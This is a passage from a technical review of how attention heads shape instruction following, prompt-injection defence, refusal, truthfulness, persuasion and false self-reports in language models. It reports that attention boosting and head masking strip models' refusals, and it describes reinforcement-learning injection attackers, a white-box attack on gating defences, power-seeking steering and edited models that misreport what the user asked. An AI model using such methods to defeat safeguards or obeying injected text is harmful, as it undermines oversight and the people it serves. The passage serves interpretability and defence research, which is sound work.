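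If models fail to follow an instruction because they attend to it too little, increasing that attention should help. Three methods do this at run time, without retraining the model.

The oldest is PASTA, introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023). The user marks part of the prompt, and in selected heads PASTA multiplies the attention weights on everything else by 0.01, then rescales so that the weights sum to one. To select the heads, the researchers steer each one by itself on up to 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keep those that rank near the top on every task. For LLaMA-7B, 50 to 100 heads worked best.

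SpotLight, introduced in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), avoids the search by steering every head in every layer, but only where the marked text receives less than a target share of attention, usually 0.1. If the current share is $\psi$, it adds $\log(0.1/\psi)$ to the scores of the marked tokens. InstABoost, a simpler method from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant $B$ to the instruction's scores everywhere, which multiplies the instruction's attention weights by $M = e^B$ before rescaling.

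The three can act very differently on the same head. These are the instruction's shares of attention before and after, with $M = 5$ for InstABoost:

| Before | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

PASTA removes almost all attention to the prompt outside the emphasized text. This is probably why steering every head with it made LLaMA-7B perform worse than no steering, whereas SpotLight, which changes attention less, works when applied to every head.

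PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's rate of producing valid JSON on request from 60.0% to 96.6%, or to 88.2% when the profiling tasks didn't include this one. Across seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight raised the average share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from about 43% to 51%. When the instructions appeared only at the start of a conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over five turns without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it.

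Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B over 15 tasks. The figures are average success rates by type of task.

| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Answering questions | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
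| Avoiding toxicity | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Success in the jailbreaking row means that the model drops its refusals, which counts against treating boosting as a safety measure. The methods strengthen whichever instruction someone marks, good or bad. A steering vector in a random direction scored 0.83 on the same tasks, better than InstABoost, so an intervention can change this behaviour without acting on the mechanism that normally controls it.

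### What boosting costs

Increasing attention to the instruction leaves less for the other tokens, and the model can then do worse at the task itself. With PASTA, GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, but the JSON contained the right answer only 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1%. With SpotLight set to an attention target of 0.4, a model told to sound sad didn't answer a question about the definition of art and wrote only about its sadness.

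Guardieiro and colleagues explain the trade-off with a model in which each layer applies if-then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the strength that the competing rules need to override the instruction by roughly

$$\frac{m\,e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, four competing rules and $e^B = 5$, the factor is 9/5, or 1.8. The same boost also weakens *useful* competing rules, including the ones that carry the user's question. The model is useful for thinking about this trade-off, but its premise is that attention determines which rules win, so it isn't evidence that attention does so in a real language model.

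SpotLight also increased the time Llama 3.1 8B took on one benchmark from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds per prompt, and it uses more memory because it rules out some caching. Raising its target made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more requests that only looked harmful.

### Why a successful boost doesn't identify the cause

Boosting attention to an instruction can make a model follow it even when the failure had another cause. Suppose a head gives an instruction a weight of 0.4 and copies a signal of strength 1 from it, and the model complies if the product is at least 0.3. On another prompt, the weight is still 0.4 but the signal's strength is only 0.5, perhaps because an earlier layer encoded the instruction poorly. The product is 0.2, so the model fails. Raising the weight to 0.6 brings the product to 0.3 and the model complies, even though the weaker signal caused the failure.

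Patching the attention pattern and the values separately could show which one caused the model to fail to follow an instruction, but the boosting studies mainly test whether the model complies after the boost. Venkateswaran and Contractor show a case where Qwen2.5 7B violated an instruction while attending very little to it. But they averaged that attention over all heads, many of which may never attend to instructions, so a low average may be normal.

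The cases where boosting doesn't help may be more informative. InstABoost barely changed results on question answering and toxicity, and SpotLight brought no improvement on requirements such as being helpful or supportive. If a model still fails after its heads attend more to the instruction, too little attention probably wasn't the main problem. It could still have been one of several problems, or the boost could have done as much harm as good. Taken together, I think the boosting results suggest that too little attention often limits compliance with simple, checkable requests, but is seldom why a model fails at tasks it lacks the ability to do.

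### Gates that limit what each head reads

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, go the other way and reduce attention to text that might contain an injection. The application labels each token as trusted (such as the user's request), untrusted (such as a tool's output) or part of the chat template. Each head then learns a gate for every pair of labels, and the attention weight becomes

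$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} \sigma(g_{c_i c_m})\, e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, $g$ is the head's table of learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps each of them to a value between 0 and 1. If a head splits its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction, a gate of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second changes the split to 0.91 and 0.09. If every token has the same label, the gates cancel and the head behaves as before.

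Training changes only the gates. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, and each head has nine gates, for a total of 46,080 trained parameters. SecAlign, a leading defence that fine-tunes the model, trains 349 million. Both methods learn from the same kind of data, pairs of answers in which one follows the user and the other follows the injection.

| | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
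| GPT-OSS-20B: success of the best trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: exam questions after five examples (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: success of the best trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: exam questions after five examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: attack success on AgentDojo | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: tasks completed on AgentDyn, no attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

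The trained attackers are language models that use reinforcement learning to find injections that work against a given target. The 10% probably makes the gated model look slightly more secure than it is. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded so rarely (3.2% of the time in training) that it had little to learn from, and the best attack on the gated model came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. An attacker with full access to the weights still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the other two versions.

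The last row shows the clearest drawback of the gates. With them, Llama completed barely half as many AgentDyn tasks as before. Some tasks require a model to follow instructions in outside material, such as the steps for installing software, and the gates can't distinguish those instructions from an attack, which may partly explain the drop.

This is better evidence about attention than the boosting results. The query, key, value and MLP weights all stay frozen, so any change in the gated model's behavior must start with a change in some head's attention weights. Turning all heads away from untrusted text equally didn't match the learned gates when Shilov and colleagues tried it on GPT-OSS-20B. Cutting the relative weight of untrusted tokens to about a quarter in every head left attack success on AgentDojo at 11.1%, with 60.8% of tasks completed under attack. Cutting it to about a tenth lowered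 attack success to 1.5%, but also lowered task completion to 50.8%. With the learned gates, attack success was 1.1% and task completion was 59.6%. The heads that make a model obey untrusted text therefore seem to be at least partly different from the heads it needs to read that text.

A minority of heads learned to attend *more* to untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model detect injections, and tested this by asking GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. With only those heads' gates switched on, the model flagged 28.2% of injections, up from 11.0% with no gates. With all the gates on, it flagged 3.1%, so the full defence makes the model less likely to flag an injection as well as less likely to obey it.

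### Blocking a token also removes its content

If a head's gate on an injected instruction is nearly closed, the head receives almost nothing from it, and the result is much the same as if the instruction were absent. Closing the gates on any text that affects the answer would change the answer, so this result doesn't show that injections work by capturing attention. The gates do add selectivity, because the model could still use the rest of the untrusted text.

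Besides changing where the answer attends, the gates act when untrusted tokens are the queries, so they alter the stream vectors at those tokens and the keys and values that later layers compute from them. Shilov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from GPT-OSS-20B's activations whether a token came from the user or from a tool. By this measure, the gated model's activations were more tool-like on tool outputs and less user-like on injected instructions. Part of the protection may therefore come from a change in what the heads copy.

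Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. To switch the reasoning off, the chat template inserts an empty "thinking" block of four tokens just before the answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked which attention heads make the model respond to this block.

About 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model give it 10% or more. Zhu and colleagues set the attention from the answer to the block to zero in chosen heads and rescaled the remaining attention in those heads. They then measured how far the model moved towards its thinking mode, both in its activations (0 for no movement, 1 for the full difference between the modes) and in its next-token predictions. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,152 heads.

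| Change | Shift in activations | Shift in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the block from the prompt | 1.03 | 93% |
| Block attention to it in all heads | 1.11 | 89% |
| Block it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% |
| Block it in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 | 3% |
| Block it in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% |
| Block it in a random 1% of heads | 0.00 | 0% |

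So about a dozen heads account for roughly half of the effect. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the top 1% of heads accounted for less, with shifts of 0.11 and 25%. The models read fixed answers instead of writing new ones, so the experiment shows a change in internal state and predictions, but not that the model would start reasoning at length.

The first two rows are nearly the same because masking attention to the block everywhere is close to deleting it. The experiment identifies the heads through which the block acts, but it can't separate how those heads select the block from the information they get there. The random heads are also a weak control because most heads hardly attend to the block, so masking that attention would have little effect.

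Zhu and colleagues found that the same heads matter when training changes the behaviour. Reinforcement learning with thinking switched off raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 0.17 to 0.43 and moved its activations towards the thinking mode. Putting the output of a single layer 18 head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of this shift. That head gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block. But the patch replaced the head's whole output, so it doesn't show whether training changed where the head attends or what it copies from there.

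### Nobody has yet explained the preference

No published study appears to have traced which query and key features make a head attend more to an injected instruction than to the user's. Hung and colleagues found heads whose attention shifts to the injected instruction, and Shilov and colleagues showed that changing attention head by head can protect a model against injection, but neither result explains why the injected text gets the higher attention score.

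The softmax depends only on differences between query-key scores, so a focus score can't show whether the injected instruction's score rose or the user instruction's score fell. In the first case the injection attracts the head, and in the second something suppresses the user's instruction. A defence would have to handle the two cases differently.

Injected text might get a high score because the head's query matches anything phrased as a command, whoever wrote it. The query might instead favour recent text, which would give an injection in the latest tool output an advantage whatever its wording. Or it might match commands from the user, and the injected text might resemble one closely enough to match too. The probe results fit this last explanation, and Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which injections succeeded more often when their tokens looked more like the user's. But probes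 show what information the activations contain, and a head's QK circuit may not use it.

The tools to test these ideas already exist. Researchers could use the method from *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* to test whether an attention head responds to the source of a command, by placing the same sentence in the user's message and in a tool's output, at matched distances from the query. If the head's scores barely differ, it isn't using the source. If they differ, QK attribution could identify the features responsible, and researchers could scale those features inside the head's QK circuit alone. If the model then went back to following the user's instruction, that would be the first good evidence that where the head attended, and not the content of the injected text, had caused the model to obey the injection.

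## Whether refusal, truthfulness and deception depend on attention

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, such as requests to write malware. Researchers have gone further with refusal than with prompt injection by separating, across a whole model, where heads attend from what they copy. Cheng and colleagues used a steering vector to make three open models refuse or comply, and it worked almost as well when they froze the attention patterns. But a steering vector adds the signal for refusal at every token, so it matters little which tokens the heads attend to. Studies of truthfulness and of refusal without steering have found a larger role for attention.

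### Steering refusal with attention frozen

The steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues made the models refuse harmless requests by adding this vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer. Subtracting it made the models answer harmful requests. Without steering, the models answered at least 99% of the harmless test requests and at most 4% of the harmful ones.

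The researchers froze the attention patterns by running the model twice for each new token. The first run, without steering, supplied every head's attention weights. The second run used the steering vector with those stored weights and produced the token. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct effect, subtracting it from the input to the value matrices in one test and from the input to the MLPs in the other.

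The table shows the percentage of requests that the models answered, in the order Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

| Change | Harmless requests, steered to refuse | Harmful requests, steered to comply | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3, 2 | 80, 85, 83 | |
| Attention patterns frozen | 3, 14, 7 | 74, 70, 70 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57, 99, 49 | 6, 25, 33 | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on values removed | 35, 89, 19 | 20, 47, 37 | 47.00 |
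| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 29, 53, 62 | 57, 9, 50 | 45.17 |

The average loss of 8.83 percentage points is about 10% of what steering achieved. The loss is larger for getting past refusals (6 to 15 points) than for causing them (3 to 11 points). The losses in the last column overlap, so they are not shares of one total.

Cheng and colleagues also ranked the connections through which the vector acts, and almost none of the most important ones led into a query or a key. The ranking alone would be weak evidence, because it used integrated gradients, and gradient methods can miss queries and keys. The freezing experiment doesn't depend on gradients. That experiment tested only this one vector, but in the two smaller models, vectors trained by two other methods acted through largely the same connections.

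### Why a vector at every token needs little help from attention

Let $r$ be the steering vector. Leaving out normalisation, position and the scale factor, the score between two steered positions is

$$(x_i + r)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + r) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + r^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\,r + r^\top W_{QK}\,r$$

The last two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax, like the shared key vector that Torop and colleagues analysed. Of the three new terms, only $r^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, which comes from the change in the query, can affect the attention weights.

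The values behave quite differently. Because the attention weights sum to one,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,(x_j + r) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j + W_{OV}\,r$$

So every head writes the extra vector $W_{OV}\,r$ wherever it attends. Cheng and colleagues call a normalised version of this vector the steering value vector. When they translated these vectors into vocabulary, one head in Gemma gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for a steering vector that was unreadable when translated directly. Freezing the values loses 64 points, and removing this direct effect accounts for 47 of them. The heads would therefore make much of their contribution to refusal steering whatever their attention patterns were.

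The cancellation is only approximate in real models. Normalisation makes $r$ reach different keys at slightly different strengths, rotary encoding makes the third term depend on the distance between the tokens, and in later layers the steering can change different tokens in different ways. The freezing experiment blocks all of these effects together with the change in the query, and their total is only 8.83 points.

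This is a substantive finding about these vectors, since the query term could have redirected many heads. It is weaker evidence about how a model refuses without a steering vector. When someone asks for malware, a few words of the request indicate harm, and their effect has to travel to the position where the answer begins, a step that a steering vector skips.

There is also a more general reason not to equate the two. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that make a model turn verbs into the past tense or translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs at that layer when the model does the task. Vectors the same size as the normal change had little effect. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, and neither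 involves refusal. The refusal vector isn't oversized in this way, because it is an average difference that occurs naturally, added with a multiplier of 1. But that difference was measured at a single token position, and the steering adds it at every position.

Cheng and colleagues tested one concept, refusal, at one layer in each model, and they say some of their findings may be specific to refusal.

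### Removing the heads that support refusal

Ablation studies come closer to showing how refusal normally happens. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled heads in Llama-2-7b-chat in two ways. The first was to shrink the query or key matrix almost to zero, which makes all the scores nearly equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. The second was to shrink the value matrix, so the head attends as before but writes almost nothing.

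They selected heads by how much ablating them changed the model's internal representation of harmful requests. The figures are the increase in the share of harmful requests the model answered, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| Ablation | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Even attention | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Almost no output | +0.02 | +0.00 |

These heads appear to matter for refusal because of where they attend. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads extract the information that marks a request as harmful.

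However, the two rows mostly cover different heads, because the researchers selected heads separately for each ablation and the two top-ten lists hardly overlap. When they instead chose heads for each request, removing the heads' output also had a clear effect (+0.22 and +0.30, compared with +0.46 and +0.50 for even attention).

Forcing a head to attend evenly also puts it in an unusual state. A head that normally attends to an attention sink writes very little, but with even attention it writes an average of everything in the prompt. This unfamiliar signal could disrupt refusal even if the head had never helped with it. The most important head was in layer 2, early enough for such a disturbance to spread widely. However, the model's scores on ordinary tasks fell only a little, so the damage wasn't general, though the model sometimes produced nonsense when more than about three heads were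 ablated.

Applying both ablations to the same heads would help separate two explanations. If spreading attention evenly broke refusal but removing the heads' output didn't, the cause would be what the heads wrongly add, not the loss of information they normally retrieve. A less disruptive test would replace the heads' attention patterns with those from a similar but harmless request.

Zhou and colleagues also put the pretrained model's attention weights into the safety-trained model, which still refused nearly as well. So the heads could probably already attend to the right places before safety training, and the training seems to have changed what the rest of the model does with their output.

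Many ablations don't separate a head's choice of token from the content it copies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by how strongly their output at the last token pointed in the refusal direction, then masked the top heads' outputs, which made models much easier to misuse. But masking removes both the choice of token and the copied content, and the ranking favours heads that write the refusal signal over heads that find the harmful words.

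### Making a model more truthful through its queries

Torop and colleagues steered queries and values separately, so their results show what a change in attention can do without a change in values at the same head. If $q$ is the vector added to a head's query and $\alpha$ its strength, then, leaving out rotary encoding, the ratio between two attention weights becomes

$$\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\tilde A_{ik}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\, q^\top (k_j - k_k)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big)$$

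For example, if a head divides its attention equally between two answer options and the exponent is 1, the split changes to 0.73 and 0.27.

They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For other traits, such as a desire for power, a language model rated the answers from 1 to 4. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What they steered | Truthful, two options | True and informative, free answer | Power-seeking |
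|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.0% | 46.1% | 1.83 |
| Queries | 84.4% | 65.8% | 2.54 |
| Values | 79.0% | 83.1% | 2.98 |
| Both | 84.4% | 80.7% | 3.11 |

So redirecting attention is enough to make the model considerably more truthful. It works best when the prompt contains the right answer, and Torop and colleagues suggest this is because the heads then have something useful to attend to. For free-form answers, steering the values works better. Gemma 2 9B showed the same ordering, with smaller gains.

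The queries could also be steered three to eight times as strongly as the values before the text degraded. A vector added to the input of an attention layer moves both by the same multiple, so the values limit how strong it can be, and the queries move much less than they could. The refusal vector is similarly limited because it also feeds into both queries and values. That may be part of why freezing attention had so little effect.

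Redirecting attention can make a model miss information in its prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that on ordinary tasks fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention, and that steering the queries drew attention away from those tokens. With power-seeking steering, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes said that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza when it did.

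Their first remedy was to remove from the steering vector the main directions in which keys differ from one another. Removing directions that covered only 20% of the variation restored ordinary performance but also eliminated most of the gain in truthfulness. This result is only partly informative, because a vector added to a query can act only by changing the differences between scores, so a method that fully blocks those changes must also block the steering. The experiment does show that the directions steering needs are among the main ones along which keys vary.

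Their second method, key-orthogonal steering, is more selective. It removes only the parts of the vector that move attention from the important tokens to the others, and only in the 20% of heads where this shift is most likely.

| Llama 3.1 8B | True and informative | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Finding a fact in 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1% | 75.2% | 97.8% |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1% | 22.5% | 72.6% |
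| Key-orthogonal steering | 65.9% | 66.6% | 88.2% |

(The maths scores are averages over several kinds of steering, and the last column is from a test that steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks.) Most of the gain in truthfulness therefore doesn't depend on the model ignoring important parts of the prompt. Luo and colleagues think the gain comes from shifting attention *among* the important tokens, but they haven't tested this directly.

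These findings are consistent with the refusal result. The refusal vector could act through attention, values and MLPs, and it acted mostly through the last two, whereas query steering can act only by changing attention patterns. Testing whether truthfulness relies on attention more than refusal does would require adding a truthfulness vector to the residual stream while freezing the attention patterns.

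### Persuading a model to give a false answer

Steering experiments show what can change a model's answer, but not what normally makes it say something false. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied a case where ordinary text leads a model to a false answer. They gave models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for one wrong option. They looked at questions that a model got right with the neutral sentence and wrong with the persuasive passage. This is close to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user against the evidence, but the pressure comes from an argument rather than from the user's stated opinion.

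In all four model families tested, a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama 3, the most important was head 24 in layer 17. Replacing its whole output with its output from the neutral prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, so nearly 90% of what this head contributes to the error comes from attending to the wrong option.

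The head's OV circuit explains why. It copies the identity of whichever option the head attends to, and hardly mixes the options at all. Sun and colleagues also found a simple approximation of the QK circuit,

$$s_{ij} \approx (u_q^\top x_i)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\,u_k)\,(u_k^\top x_j)$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are single directions on the query and key sides. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the option with the largest $u_k^\top x_j$ gets the most attention. When they increased this quantity in the head's key for one option, the model chose that option more often. Adding the same signal to the values, or adding a random one to the keys, did almost nothing.

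They then traced the signal back to earlier heads that attend to the key words of the persuasive passage, such as the name of the wrong country. Patching the outputs of those earlier layers changed the answer, but not when they held the later heads' attention fixed. Copying only the changed attention patterns into a fresh run reproduced much of the effect. The later heads therefore go wrong because of where they attend, and they attend there because of the content the earlier heads copied.

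The model's keys still contain information that could distinguish the right option from the persuasive one. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the key matrices of the important heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and kept about 95% of the answers to neutral prompts. Reversing the correction made the models easier to persuade.

The same kind of heads mattered when a retrieved web document contained an instruction to prefer that document, a form of prompt injection. This comes close to the explanation missing from research on injection. It shows why the later heads attend to the promoted document, but not why the earlier heads respond to the instruction. The correction was also less selective here and changed 18% to 32% of the choices on clean prompts.

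Multiple-choice questions favour this kind of mechanism because the prompt already contains every possible answer and the model only has to select one. Query steering was also strongest when the options were in the prompt. Sun and colleagues leave open whether persuasion works the same way when a model writes freely.

### Lying, and false reports about internal states

The evidence on deception itself is limited. None of the experiments described here involves a model that misleads someone for its own purposes, and few distinguish the role of attention from that of copying.

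Instructed lying is the easiest form of deception to study, because the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Guo and Ren, 2023) used probes and patching to study it on true-false questions. Patching a head's full output doesn't separate the effect of where the head attends from the effect of what it copies. Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making models more truthful, has the same limitation, because it adds vectors to the outputs of selected heads after they have attended and copied. In a comparison by Torop and colleagues, it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 46.1% to 67.1%, about as much as query steering did.

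The concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku remain better evidence that judgements of truth depend on attention, because Kamath and colleagues changed only the query and the answer flipped. But those heads help decide whether a statement is true, and a lying model could judge this correctly and then say the opposite.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report their own internal states accurately. The researchers gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of the ten or at none, and asked the model which one they had changed. The text was identical every time, so it couldn't reveal the answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters located the change 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, also reported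 a change in over a third of the runs that had none.

Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. To test the router heads' attention, the researchers changed one token but forced these heads to attend next to a different one. The position they had redirected attention to became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. This is good evidence that a model's report about itself can be false because a head attends to the wrong place.

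For the gate heads, Zou and colleagues mainly replaced whole outputs, which doesn't separate the two circuits. However, they found that changes in the keys were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts that the models located more accurately as for other concepts, but matched the query 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a model detects a change may depend more on the match between query and key than on the size of the change. The researchers haven't tested this by intervening on that match.

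These behaviors probably depend on more than attention. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers asked Gemma 3 27B whether it detected an injected thought, and traced the detection mainly to features in MLPs. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to deny having internal states, which would make some denials inaccurate.

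*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) gives the clearest case of a false report that attention does not explain. Ou edited the activations of reasoning models, which made them misreport what the user had asked for and answer the wrong request. In the two models whose attention Ou examined, the positions where the answer begins attended two to three times more than usual to the true topic. With that attention blocked, the edited models still wrote about the false topic every time, while the unedited models lost the topic completely. An attention plot would therefore wrongly suggest that the edited models were relying heavily on the true topic.

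Ou found the same thing in the name mover heads that complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After an edit that introduced the name "Alice", the heads still attended to "Mary", the correct name, at least as strongly as before, but they wrote "Alice" because the edit had replaced the content they were reading. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the head attended to the wrong place and accurately copied what was there. Ou's edit is artificial, so the result shows that a false statement can arise in this way, but not that a model's ordinary falsehoods do.
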